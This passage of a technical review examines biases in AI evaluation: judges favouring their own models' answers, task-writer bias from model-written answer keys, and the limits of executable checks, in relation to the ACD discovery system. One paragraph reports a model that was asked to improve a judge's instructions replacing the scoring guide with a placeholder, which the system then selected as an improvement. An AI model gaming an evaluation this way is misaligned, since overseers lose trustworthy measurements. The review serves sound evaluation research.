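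Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct rated itself lower than the outside models did. It gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, while the outside models gave it 54.5%. Without the subtraction, its rating would look like mild self-preference, because Llama put Qwen's win rate at 50.0%.

Self-preference seemed to shrink as models grew. When judging its own answers against those of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points and the 14-billion-parameter version by only 2.1. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models judge more fairly, but the smallest model's figure could also come from guessing. A model that small loses nearly every comparison with the Llama model, so it would overrate itself by more than 40 points if it picked winners at random.

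Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this explanation using data released by Chen and colleagues. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival model's, and replaced the judge's answer with one from another model that was also worse than the rival's. A judge that is just guessing should vote for the replacement as often as for its own answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Instruct judges on open-ended questions.

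| Judge's size (billions of parameters) | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest model was effectively choosing at random. The larger ones made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but a larger share of those mistakes was specific to their own answers. Self-preference had appeared to fall with model size, but it therefore rises, at least in this family and on this set of questions. On a reading test with known answers, Llama 3.1 8B was 7.6 points less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers. Across repeats of four earlier studies, about half the results remained statistically significant after this correction.

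Other studies find little self-preference or the reverse. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an apparent self-preference in blind scoring disappeared when the researchers excluded two judges that gave inflated scores and barely distinguished good work from bad. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark on child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to fail their own family's answers less often, except for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also agreed least with human annotators.

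Studies disagree on whether GPT-4o favours its own answers. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used chess-style Elo ratings to compare each judge's rating of itself with the average rating from the other judges. On one benchmark, GPT-4o rated itself 38% lower than the others did, while GLM-4-Flash rated itself 90% higher. Elo has no natural zero, so the direction of these differences means more than the percentages. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that GPT-4o favoured itself, but they used human ratings as their standard, whereas the other judges in *UDA* may also have overrated GPT-4o. Without a test on ACD's own tasks, we can't assume that GPT-4o favours itself there.

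### Why a judge might favour familiar answers

An early explanation was that models recognize their own writing. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models better at picking out their own news summaries also favoured them more. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because the judges in *Who Judges Matters* never saw their own answers and still favoured their families. Ansari and colleagues also repeated 200 of their medical questions while showing which model wrote each answer, which should have made it easier for judges to favour their own model deliberately. The average self-preference instead fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

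A second explanation is that judges prefer text to which they assign a high probability. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token (a word or part of a word), and these probabilities tend to be higher for text from its own family. Awuni and colleagues measured an average log-probability per token of −0.69 for answers from the judge's family and −1.38 for the others, so tokens from the judge's family were about twice as probable on average. When they added this measure to their regression, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116.

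Familiarity may not cause 61% of the effect, because coefficients in this kind of regression can shift when researchers add a variable that isn't a cause. Predictable text may also be better, and the familiarity measure covered only the first 400 characters of each answer. The remaining coefficient was statistically significant, so familiarity as measured here doesn't explain the whole effect. A better test would make answers less predictable without changing their quality.

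Chen and colleagues came closest to such a test by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its own answers against those of the 70-billion-parameter model in its family, its excess win rate fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 after the rewriting. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 8.4 to 5.9 against a larger model in its own family. Style probably explains part of the preference, but the rewriting may also have narrowed the gap in quality between the answers. With a smaller gap, a judge that was partly guessing would overrate its own answers by less, even if style had no effect on its choices.

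Shared training data may also affect how much judges favour their own answers. Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same conversations, and the resulting models overrated their own answers by only 2.1 and 1.1 points. The standard chat versions, trained on different data, overrated theirs by more, although the paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for them.

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models write image captions and score the captions. All 12 favoured their own, and LLaVA-1.5 also favoured captions from other LLaVA models. The researchers suspect that this family preference comes from reused components and overlapping training data. If so, having the same developer only roughly predicts which judges will favour which models.

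The third explanation is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. In one of Koyama and colleagues' examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption with a made-up detail and scored it far higher than the other judges did. A model that misreads a picture when writing a caption will probably misread it the same way when grading the caption. Rewriting the caption in another style wouldn't help, because the false detail would still be there.

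Roytburg and colleagues' test can't show whether a judge accepts its own wrong answer because of the particular error or because it prefers its own text, since the replacement answers were wrong but not necessarily in the same way. Another test could give the judge a different model's answer with the same error. If the judge accepts both answers equally often, the cause is the error rather than who wrote the answer.

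### GPT-4o and Llama3-8B on the same tasks

Lu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's lead over Llama3-8B was smallest on creative tasks. These tasks are the most likely to need the judge, so self-preference should have widened the gap there. The result is only weak evidence against a very large effect, because Llama3-8B may be much better at stories than at multi-step reasoning.

GPT-4o also had little room to raise its own scores, because its success rate was already 97.5% on poetry and 94.2% on storytelling with constraints. Any preference for its own answers would have to appear mainly as extra failures for Llama3-8B, and a lenient judge fails few answers from any model. But even a small gap could be due entirely to preference if the two models' stories were equally good.

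More judges could separate these possibilities. Suppose GPT-4o passes 96% of its own stories and 88% of Llama3-8B's, and a Claude model then grades the same stories. These figures are invented, but they show how two different explanations can fit the same verdicts from GPT-4o:

| | GPT-4o's stories passed | Llama3-8B's stories passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 96% | 88% | 8 points |
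| Claude as judge, if GPT-4o has no preference | 90% | 82% | 8 points |
| Claude as judge, if the gap is all preference | 86% | 86% | 0 points |

Claude is stricter in both cases, but this matters little because the comparison is between the gaps. Lu and colleagues have data for only the first row, which fits either explanation.

A fuller design would have GPT-4o, a second GPT model, a Llama model and a Claude model each grade both sets of answers. The second GPT model would help separate family preference from self-preference, since it didn't write any of the answers. With one answer per task from each subject, each judge would grade at most 5,320 answers, and fewer in practice because code would score some of them.

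Even with new judges, human ratings of a sample would still be necessary. A weak judge such as Llama3-8B might often guess, and its guesses would help the weaker subject, Llama3-8B itself. GPT-4o would also still have written all the tasks.

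## What changes when the judge's model also wrote the tasks?

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and also writes the answer key for a test. If it gives the same answers again when it takes the test, it scores 100%. A second model is also right 70% of the time, but its mistakes are independent of the first model's, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer one time in ten. Its answers match the key with probability

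0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.499

so it scores about 50%. The models are equally good, yet the test puts them 50 points apart. On 21% of the questions, the second model is right and loses the mark because the key is wrong. A better judge wouldn't help, since even a line of code that compares each answer with the key would give these scores.

*Task-writer bias* is the advantage a model gains when it wrote the tasks or answer keys. Unlike self-preference, it doesn't depend on which model judges. ACD can have both biases when GPT-4o writes, answers and judges the tasks.

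Real mistakes can be more lopsided than in this example. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) asked models whether a given version of a software package meets a stated requirement. One question is whether version 2 satisfies "==2.0.*" under Python's rules. It does, because the rules treat 2 as 2.0. GPT-5.1 got this and 25 similar questions wrong, while Claude Opus 4.6 got all 26 right. Programs supplied the answer key. If GPT-5.1 had written the key and made the same mistakes, it would have scored 26 out of 26 and Claude would have scored 0.

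### Writing the test, scoring it, or doing both

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tried to separate the effect of writing tests from the effect of judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 translated texts into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, and each model also helped to run the evaluation in one of three ways:

- It wrote the tests, 200 source texts per language, and a separate scoring program rated the translations.
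- It evaluated translations of 200 human-written texts per language, on a scale from 1 to 6.
- It did both.

Xu and colleagues turned the scores for each text into a ranking of the three translators and averaged the ranks. They define bias as

bias = a model's rank on its own evaluation − its average rank on its peers' evaluations

Rank 1 is the best, so a negative figure means that a model places itself higher than its peers do.

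| Role | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the tests | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Evaluates (human-written tests) | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Does both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Every model that both wrote and judged the tasks gave itself the best average rank, though Gemini showed no bias on Kurdish. Claude's average rank was 1.12 on its own benchmark, but 1.56 on Gemini's and 1.78 on GPT's, where it came last both times. Someone using these averages to choose a translator would have picked whichever model made the benchmark.

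Xu and colleagues conclude that the two sources of bias compound. All three models showed significantly more bias when they both wrote the tests and evaluated than when they only wrote the tests. But only Claude was more biased when it did both than when it only evaluated, and the figures for Gemini and GPT went down. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing these rows directly, because the human-written texts differ from the model-written ones. Even so, their results are good evidence that judging adds to the bias from writing, and much weaker evidence that writing adds to the bias from judging. ACD uses a judge in any case, so its users need to know whether having the same model write the tasks adds to the judge's bias.

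Measuring a model's bias against its peers' rankings can also overstate that bias, because the peers favour themselves too. For example, if three translation models are equally good, each one's benchmark might put its own model first and split the other two evenly. Each model then gets rank 1 from itself and an average rank of 2.5 from its peers, for a measured bias of −1.5. A fair benchmark would give each an average rank of 2, so the real advantage is one place.

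### Why a model's own texts suit it

Xu and colleagues propose that each model writes repetitively in its own way, and that this kind of text is then easier for it to translate and score. Although their prompt asked for varied topics, styles and lengths, a model's Bemba and Aymara texts were more similar to its own texts on other topics than to the other models' texts.

Some texts broke down into repetition. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts and 5.8% of GPT's, the same short phrases recurred at least ten times. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats the word "lurawinak" dozens of times, but Gemini translated it as a tidy English sentence that ends with "various other activities". The other models removed the repetition somewhat less often. For Gemini's broken Bemba texts, it survived in 81% of Gemini's own translations, 87% of GPT's and 95% of Claude's.

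These breakdowns can't be the main cause of the bias. Claude had no breakdowns, and GPT had far fewer than Gemini but about twice the bias when it only wrote the tests. General similarity among a model's texts is a better candidate. Xu and colleagues tested this by comparing the 50 of each model's 200 texts that were most similar to the rest with the 50 that were least similar. With the least similar texts, the bias from writing shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini and from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT. For Claude it disappeared, going from −0.205 to 0.045.

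The filter helped less when the models also evaluated the translations. Claude's bias then moved only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT's hardly changed. Varying the tests does little to correct a judge's preference for its own model's answers. ACD's novelty filter may not help much either, because two task families on different topics can pass it even if they share the scientist's wording habits.

Asking a model to write an answer with each task may also steer it towards tasks it does well. When the models wrote a reference translation with each text, their translations scored better than when they wrote the text alone. Gemini's error score on Bemba fell from 8.49 to 2.73. Xu and colleagues infer that models avoid texts they can't translate well, though the texts may have been easier for any translator. Unless it leaves the scoring to the judge, ACD's scientist has a similar incentive to choose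 problems it can solve, because it can't write a correct answer key for the others.

These effects are probably not the same size in ACD, which works mainly in English. When the three models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, the bias from both writing the texts and judging the translations was at most 0.15 in either direction. In a test with English chatbot prompts, it was −0.018 for Gemini, −0.205 for GPT and 0.005 for Claude. Part of this improvement may be because some scores were already so high that bias could barely raise them. On translations from Chinese to English, every evaluator gave all three models nearly full marks.

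### Wrong keys, familiar topics and familiar wording

Unlike translation tasks, the questions in *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) have a single correct answer, which makes them a closer match for the tasks that ACD scores with code. Seven models, including GPT-4o, each wrote questions and answer keys in mathematics and language understanding, and each model then took all the tests.

Because the tests varied in difficulty, Yuan and colleagues divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models. Models had higher ratios on tests they had written themselves than on an established human-made benchmark, by an average of 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, a difference of 0.103 equals about six percentage points of accuracy.

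To find the cause, they let the model supply only one part of the test at a time:

| Source of bias | What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | The key to human-written questions | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
| Question domain | The questions, but not their final wording or key | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Style | A rewording of human-written questions | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

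Wrong labels are the largest of the three parts, as the opening example suggests, but the percentages are rough. They are shares of the three parts' sum, which in mathematics is a third larger than the inflation it is supposed to explain. Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of labels on human-written questions, but a model that writes its own questions can stick to ones it knows how to answer, and would then make fewer mistakes in the answer key.

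The figures for question domain also depend on a model. Yuan and colleagues needed people to reword the generated questions and write a correct answer key, but used OpenAI's o3-mini instead. If o3-mini made some of the same mistakes as the models being tested, part of the label effect would be counted as a domain effect. Still, the label effect in mathematics would have to shrink by almost three-quarters to match the domain effect.

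The human-made benchmarks are also a biased baseline. A statistical test suggested that several of the models, including GPT-4o in language understanding, had seen the benchmark questions during training. This would raise their scores on the human-made tests and hide some of the inflation in their scores on the tests they wrote themselves.

Yuan and colleagues also proved that labels favour their writers on average. Let *p*ᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. If the model writes the key and later answers the question afresh, the two match with probability Σ *p*ᵢ(*y*)², summed over the possible answers. Averaged over *T* models, this exceeds the match rate with a key from a randomly chosen model by

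(1 / 2*T*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y (*p*ᵢ(*y*) − *p*ⱼ(*y*))²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so on average models score at least as well on their own answer keys as on other models' keys. This advantage depends only on how much the models' answers differ, not on whether they are correct. It is zero if all the models give the same answers, even if those answers are wrong.

An individual model can be an exception and match another model's key more often than its own. If it gives one answer 60% of the time and a second answer 40% of the time, it scores 52% against its own key (0.6² + 0.4²). It would score 60% against the key of a model that always gives the first answer.

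### Mixing the writers

Yuan and colleagues' method, Silencer, has several models write the benchmark together. Each model first combines the topics that all the models suggested into a broader list. It then writes its questions, and randomly chosen models reword them. Next, it sees the other models' answers and reasoning, and reconsiders its answer key. Finally, Silencer merges the models' benchmarks, giving more weight to those whose results agree with the merged benchmark, and recalculates the weights until they stop changing.

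In mathematics, the average inflation was 0.121 before any of these steps. Broader topics, rewording and revised keys together reduced it only to 0.100. Merging the benchmarks with equal weights reduced it to 0.022, and adjusting the weights reduced it to 0.014. Most of the reduction therefore came from merging with equal weights, the simplest step. In a benchmark merged from seven models, each model wrote about a seventh of the questions, so its advantage shrinks even if the questions don't improve.

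The merged benchmarks also ranked models more accurately. Across three subjects and two methods of writing questions, the average correlation with scores on human-made benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The answer keys improved much less. In mathematics, o3-mini judged 87.7% of the answers in the key correct before Silencer and 89.2% after, so about one in nine was still wrong. That may be tolerable in a ranking, where errors that favour different models partly cancel out. But ACD reports individual strengths and failures, so a wrong answer in the key still produces a false finding.

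The weighting could also backfire if most of the models share a misconception, because a benchmark with the correct key would then look like the outlier. In SemVerBench, the six models tended to read the requirement ">1" in Rust's package system as anything above 1.0.0, but it means 2.0.0 or higher. All six scored around 60% on questions about this kind of requirement, compared with 56% for always giving the more common answer.

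### Newer tests of the same effect

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for model judges, provides the clearest sign of task-writer bias in 2026. A model writes pairs of conversations about a document and plants a single flaw in one of them. The judge has to say which conversation is better, where the flaw is and what type it is. When GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks, it ranked second among 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. Tang and colleagues then had Opus 4.7 write a new set with the same instructions and document pool. GPT-5.5 dropped to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose to third, while the other 19 judges kept almost the same order.

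A model may be good at spotting the kind of flaw it would plant itself. That would explain the result better than a preference for familiar text, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. Wrong labels are a less likely cause than in Silencer, since the writer's instructions fixed each flaw in advance and another model checked that it was there. The exact ranks are uncertain because the second set had only 107 usable pairs, against 652 in the first.

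Chen and Liu found that models had no significant advantage on questions written by their own family in SemVerBench, where GPT, Claude and Gemini models each wrote 60 of the 240 questions. Chen and Liu discarded the answers supplied by the question-writing models and kept a question only if two independent programs agreed on the answer. The GPT and Claude models scored 3 to 10 points higher on their own family's questions than on those from the other two families, but none of these gaps was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lower on its own questions (70.0%) than on the others (83.9%, *p* = 0.02).

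Gemini may have written the hardest questions. That would lower its score on its own questions. It would also lower the GPT and Claude models' scores on questions from other families, making them look better on their own questions by comparison. *PADMÉ* (2026), a benchmark for models that evaluate agents, has the same problem. Three models' accuracy on material they had generated themselves ranged from 9.1 points higher to 15.7 points lower than their accuracy on other material, and the paper attributes this mainly to differences in difficulty.

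A comparison of two models on each other's tasks can remove most of this problem. If *S*(*w*, *t*) is the score of model *t* on tasks that model *w* wrote, the combined advantage of models A and B on their own tasks is

[*S*(A, A) − *S*(B, A)] − [*S*(A, B) − *S*(B, B)]

If A's tasks are easier for both models by the same amount, the two brackets rise together and the difference cancels.

*MentalBench* (2026), which tests psychiatric diagnosis, shows practically no combined advantage for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 on cases they generated themselves. Gemini scored 0.4370 on its own cases and 0.4222 on GPT-5.1's, but GPT-5.1 also scored higher on Gemini's cases (0.3670) than on its own (0.3549). The combined advantage is 0.0148 − 0.0121 = 0.0027. Task-writer bias therefore doesn't appear everywhere, and its size seems to depend on what the writer supplies and what the test asks for.

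Changing which model writes the tasks has less effect on the ranking of models that wrote none of them. When Tang and colleagues left out the writers, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, the rank correlation between their two task sets was 0.979. *EpiQAL* (2026), an epidemiology benchmark, had a second model regenerate questions from a sample of 50 articles. With both writers' model families excluded, the rank correlations were 0.92, 0.76 and 1.00 on the benchmark's three parts.

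A benchmark can avoid testing models on tasks they wrote themselves. In *MathDuels* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), 19 models write mathematics problems and solve one another's. If any solver disagrees with the writer's answer key, GPT-5.4 checks the problem and can discard it or replace the key. A wrong key still gets through if every solver gives the same wrong answer. GPT-5.4 is also a contestant, and the top-rated solver, so it could cause other models to be marked wrong for not sharing its mistakes. The risk seems small in practice, because Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the same answer as GPT-5.4 on 99.4% of the problems that both accepted.

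### When the writer is looking for failures

Unlike the writers of these benchmarks, ACD's scientist revises its draft tasks after trying them on the subject. It also looks for failures, which favors tasks that its own model can't do.

This can outweigh the advantages measured above. In a trial of MathDuels with four strong models, solvers got 5.1% of problems wrong when the writers produced them in one step, and 25.0% when the writers first planned what would make a problem hard and then reworked it to be harder still. A scientist that made tasks harder for its own model in this way could make that model look worse than it would on someone else's tasks. But ACD also has an opposite effect, because the example it shows the scientist in each generation is a task family that the subject passed. Lu and colleagues' results can't show which effect was stronger, and GPT-4o's success rate partly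 reflects where the scientist stopped adjusting the tasks.

The trial runs can also reduce the number of wrong keys while raising the share that produce false successes. Suppose 100 draft tasks have a wrong key, and the subject makes the same mistake on 60 of them and gives a different answer on the other 40. Those 40 show up as failures, which gives the scientist a reason to check them, and it might correct 30. The other 60 look like ordinary passes. The share of wrong keys that favour the subject then rises from 60% to 86% (60 of the remaining 70). These numbers are invented, but the share rises whenever a failure is more likely than a pass to prompt a second look.

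Lu and colleagues gave Llama3-8B the 1,330 task families from the GPT-4o run, whose drafts had been tried out on GPT-4o. The scientist could therefore clear up instructions that GPT-4o misread, but not those that only Llama3-8B would misread. GPT-4o may also have benefited from having written the tasks and from being the judge. Its lead in multi-step reasoning may well be real, but these possible advantages make the exact size of the gap unreliable.

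The failures that one scientist model finds may also depend on how it writes questions. In *LivingArena*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten models that questioned one another over 3,600 rounds. The questioner saw its opponent's earlier answers and wrote each new question with a reference answer and a way to verify it. Three outside models had to accept the question before the opponent saw it. They rejected between 8% and 30% of each model's questions. They rejected Claude Opus 4.6's questions most often, even though it correctly answered 91.3% of the accepted questions from other models.

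The questioners pursued weaknesses. They stayed in the same subject area 20.2% of the time after a wrong answer, compared with 4.0% after a correct one. The weaknesses also persisted when the questioner changed. In areas where an opponent had already failed, it answered 18.3% of later questions from other questioners incorrectly, compared with 3.6% in areas where it had not. This suggests that many of the failures were due to the opponent's own weaknesses and not just to one questioner's questions.

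Some of that difference may only reflect the models' general ability. GPT-5.5 answered 98.6% of questions correctly and GPT-5.2 only 66.6%, so weaker models, which fail more often everywhere, must account for a disproportionate share of the areas with an earlier failure. A fairer test would compare each model's results in the areas where it had failed before with its results in other areas. The three outside models also graded the answers, and nobody has systematically checked their verdicts.

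ACD's users could apply the same idea by asking a second scientist to write new tasks for each reported strength or failure. To compare two models on each other's tasks, Lu and colleagues would only need to run Claude Sonnet 3.5 on both sets, because they already have GPT-4o's results on its own tasks and on Claude Sonnet 3.5's. The two sets contain 4,203 task families, so this would take 8,406 answers with one attempt per task. If GPT-4o as judge favours its own answers equally in both sets, that preference would also cancel out, as would any benefit to GPT-4o from the trial runs that is equal in both.

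## How much do executable checks fix?

An *executable check* scores an answer by running code, which removes several of a judge's faults. The same answer gets the same score every time, whichever model wrote it and however confident it sounds. But the code can still contain its author's mistakes about the task. One ACD task was to add 3 to 5, double the result and take away 4. If the scientist leaves out the brackets in `(3 + 5) * 2 - 4`, Python returns 9 instead of 12, and a subject that correctly answers 12 fails all five attempts.

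### Four ways to use code

How much a check proves depends on what the code does. The table pairs each use of code with an ACD task it would suit, though ACD may have scored the task differently.

| What the code does | ACD task | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computes the answer | Add, double and subtract | The program calculates something other than what the instructions ask |
| Tests a proposed solution | Solve a version of Einstein's riddle with 17 clues | The tests omit a clue or misstate it |
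| Compares the answer with a stored key | Continue a pattern of symbols | The key is wrong, or the comparison rejects an equivalent answer |
| Checks the form only | Write a story of at least 200 words | A bad story of 200 words passes |

When code computes an answer or tests a solution, nobody has to know the right answer in advance. For the riddle, a program can check the subject's arrangement against each of the 17 clues. It can also try every arrangement before the task enters the archive. If no arrangement fits, the clues contradict each other, and if several fit, the riddle has no single answer.

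When a task has a stored answer key, the code only checks whether the answer matches it. The key is as reliable as the scientist that wrote it. The code also has to accept different ways of writing the same answer, and a failure to do so may be why ACD rejected a correct pair of roots.

Checks of an answer's form are the weakest evidence of its quality, because an answer can pass them all and still be useless to the person who asked. IFEval, a widely used benchmark, consists of instructions that code can verify, and an answer passes only if it follows every instruction it was given. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used a version that covers 20 of the benchmark's 25 types of instruction. It left out the other five, including the requirement to reply in a particular language, because they needed heavier software.

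### When the interpreter supplies the answer

*Absolute Zero*, a training method that Zhao and others published in 2025, is the clearest example of a model that writes its own tasks but doesn't determine the correct answers. The model proposes coding tasks and solves them, while a program runs each proposal to check that it is valid and to obtain the correct answer. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) describes this process and tests its effects.

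There are three types of task. Suppose the model proposes a program that reverses a string and puts it in capitals, with "abc" as the input:

- In *deduction*, the solver sees the program and the input, and predicts the output, "CBA".
- In *abduction*, it sees the program and the output, and looks for an input that would produce it.
- In *induction*, it sees examples of inputs and outputs, and writes the program.

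The abduction task has eight correct answers, because each of the three letters can be upper or lower case. A check that runs the program on the solver's answer accepts all eight, while one that compares the answer with the stored input "abc" would reject seven. Induction is harder to check, because a program can reproduce all the examples and still fail on other inputs.

In the deduction and abduction tasks, a mistake by the proposer does little harm. If the model meant to sort a string but wrote a program that reverses it, the interpreter still gives the right output for the program the solver sees. ACD lacks this protection because its instructions are in English and its scoring code is in Python, so the two may not match.

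The interpreter also stays reliable as tasks get harder, because it runs a difficult program as accurately as an easy one. Chae, Alam and Rastogi sampled 800 deduction questions from different stages of training and found that the later ones were more difficult. In R-Zero, where a majority vote supplied the answers, harder questions had worse labels.

However, correct answers did not guarantee new abilities. The trained models beat the original ones when both had only a few attempts at each benchmark problem. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the training made existing abilities more dependable without extending them. They tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

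### Computing answers about images

Heakl and colleagues used a similar approach for questions about images. A model first turns each image into a structured record, such as a table of the values in a chart. Hand-written templates then use the record to generate a question and compute its answer. For an infographic that shows 1,334 for China and 340 for the United States, one question is how much higher China's figure is, and the template subtracts to get 994. The model then checks the individual facts behind the answer against the image.

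This method's higher accuracy came at a cost, because it discarded more questions than a model judge or a majority vote did. The researchers' percentages imply these counts for 500 questions:

| Source of the answer | Questions kept | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templates and fact checks | 380 | 359 | 21 |
| Model judge | 454 | 373 | 81 |
| Majority vote | 460 | 351 | 109 |

The judge kept slightly more correct answers than the templates did, but nearly four times as many wrong ones. For a system that reports individual findings, the templates are the better choice because they avoid 60 wrong answers and lose only 14 correct ones.

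Most of the remaining risk comes from errors or gaps in the record that the code reads. One question asked for the sum of the three highest values in a chart. The program added the recorded values correctly, but the record was incomplete, so the fact check removed the question. After Heakl and colleagues trained the model to read images more accurately, the share of sampled computed answers that were wrong fell from 13.2% to 3.9% with the same templates.

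The same model reads the image and checks the facts, so it could confirm its own misreadings. To test this, the researchers changed a number or a label in 247 claims, and the checker rejected 244 of them. It was less dependable on some of the claims the model had produced itself. Of those it accepted, at least two of four other models rejected 26.7% of the claims about arrows in diagrams and 8.3% of the claims about chart values. The other models may have been wrong in some cases, but checking these claims still requires a model's judgment, even with code.

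The hand-written templates also matter. In a separate test, a model wrote the question, the answer and the program. The prompt forbade it to write the answer directly into the program instead of computing it, but only 85.3% of the questions matched what their programs computed. When the model only reworded a template's question, at least 99% still matched.

ACD's scientist also writes the instructions and the scoring code, so it can make the same kind of error. The 85.3% comes from a model with 2 billion parameters, and a stronger scientist should do better.

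### Tests that share the solution's mistake

For tasks that ask for a program, the usual check is a set of unit tests. Each test runs the program on one input and compares the result with an expected output. If a model writes the tests, it may repeat the mistake it made in its solution. Suppose a task asks for the number of days from Monday to Friday, counting both. A model that overlooks "counting both" may write a program that returns 4 and a test that expects 4. Its wrong program then passes, and another model's correct program fails.

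*Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of generating tests for 200 problems from AtCoder, a programming contest site. When a model wrote both the inputs and the expected outputs, its solutions passed its own tests up to 40% more often than they passed the official tests. When the model wrote only a generator of random inputs, and a correct solution supplied the outputs, the difference was at most 5%.

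Wrong expected outputs therefore seem to cause more false successes than missing inputs do. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods also produced different inputs. Models sometimes passed all their own tests on hard problems they had failed to solve, but they didn't always pass, so even faulty tests caught some errors.

The researchers also asked models whether individual test cases were correct. Every official case was correct, so a judge that always said "correct" would have scored 100% on them. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, scored up to 90%. The models' own cases included faulty ones, and when judging these cases, the models' most common mistake was to accept a faulty one.

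A correct human solution helped models write better tests, especially for the hardest problems, but a written explanation of how to solve the problem did not help much. This is a problem for ACD because the scientist invents its tasks and has no proven solution to consult. Zhang and colleagues also found that some official contest tests missed unusual inputs and could let wrong programs through, even though contest organizers have a proven solution.

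### Checks that are too strict, and code that hides a failure

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes faults in scoring code from several months of running systems that rewrite prompts to improve an AI agent's scores. Most of the agents reviewed contracts. One check compared the passage *A* that an agent quoted with the passage *B* that a human reviewer had marked, using

overlap = words in both *A* and *B* / words in either *A* or *B*

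and required at least 0.5. Suppose the reviewer marked a clause of 40 different words, and the agent quoted only the 18 that state the obligation. The overlap is 18/40 = 0.45, so the agent fails. Wahi found that the check did reject correct quotations because they left out standard wording.

How a scoring program handles errors can also change the result. In one run, a model that was supposed to improve a judge's instructions replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no usable scores, so the program filled in 3 out of 5 for every quality. These scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ones, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the system selected the broken instructions as an improvement.

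In another run, an agent gave correct answers as a list when the scoring script expected a different data structure. The script crashed, which could give the agent a score of 0%. ACD's rule that a crash scores 0 would prevent the undeserved 3s, but it produces undeserved 0s like this. A discovery system should record crashes separately, because a crash doesn't measure what the subject can do.

### Matching a key is a different job

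Code isn't always better than a model judge, even when there is a correct answer key. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested models on mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam. GPT-5 received the official answer with each response and decided only whether the response's final answer matched it. For the 227 questions with whole-number answers, the researchers also wrote coded rules for the same check.

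The code and GPT-5 agreed on 99.31% of the 70,431 responses in which the code found a final answer. GPT-5 was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements and stricter in 132. Most of the disagreements (463) came from responses in which the code had to guess which number was the final answer. In these cases, the code typically picked a number from the middle of a long calculation, while GPT-5 read the answer the model had given. When the final answer was clearly marked or stood alone, the two disagreed on only 20 of 44,982 responses.

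The code found no final answer in another 24,641 responses, about a quarter of the total. A program that scored these as failures would have rejected many models' answers because of their layout. ACD avoids part of this problem by requiring a fixed marker before the final answer.

The 99.31% agreement rate is weak evidence of how reliable ACD's judge is when it has no answer key. GPT-5 only had to recognize equivalent answers, such as ½ and 0.5, while ACD's judge often has to work out the answer first. The agreement rate also doesn't measure whether a key is correct, since the code and the judge would both score answers against the same wrong key.

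For mathematics, the results suggest using code to compute the answer and a judge to check whether the subject's answer is equivalent. This would prevent many errors over notation without requiring the judge to solve the problem.

### Judges that run code or look things up

A judge can also use code as a tool. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence before they rule. Such a judge might run a program, search the web or open a file that an agent claims to have changed, then use the result to choose its next check. Among 34 tool-using judges that the survey classified, running code and searching were the most common methods. CodeVisionary, for instance, runs the software it is judging, analyses the source code, inspects the user interface and searches the web before giving a score.

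In ACD, a judge of this kind could calculate the volume of a frustum or look up a law the subject had cited, so it would not have to rely on its memory for facts outside the answer. But the model still chooses what to check and interprets what it finds. You et al. warn that an early mistake can carry through the later steps. For example, if the judge misreads which law the answer relies on, an accurate search will only confirm what the wrong law says.

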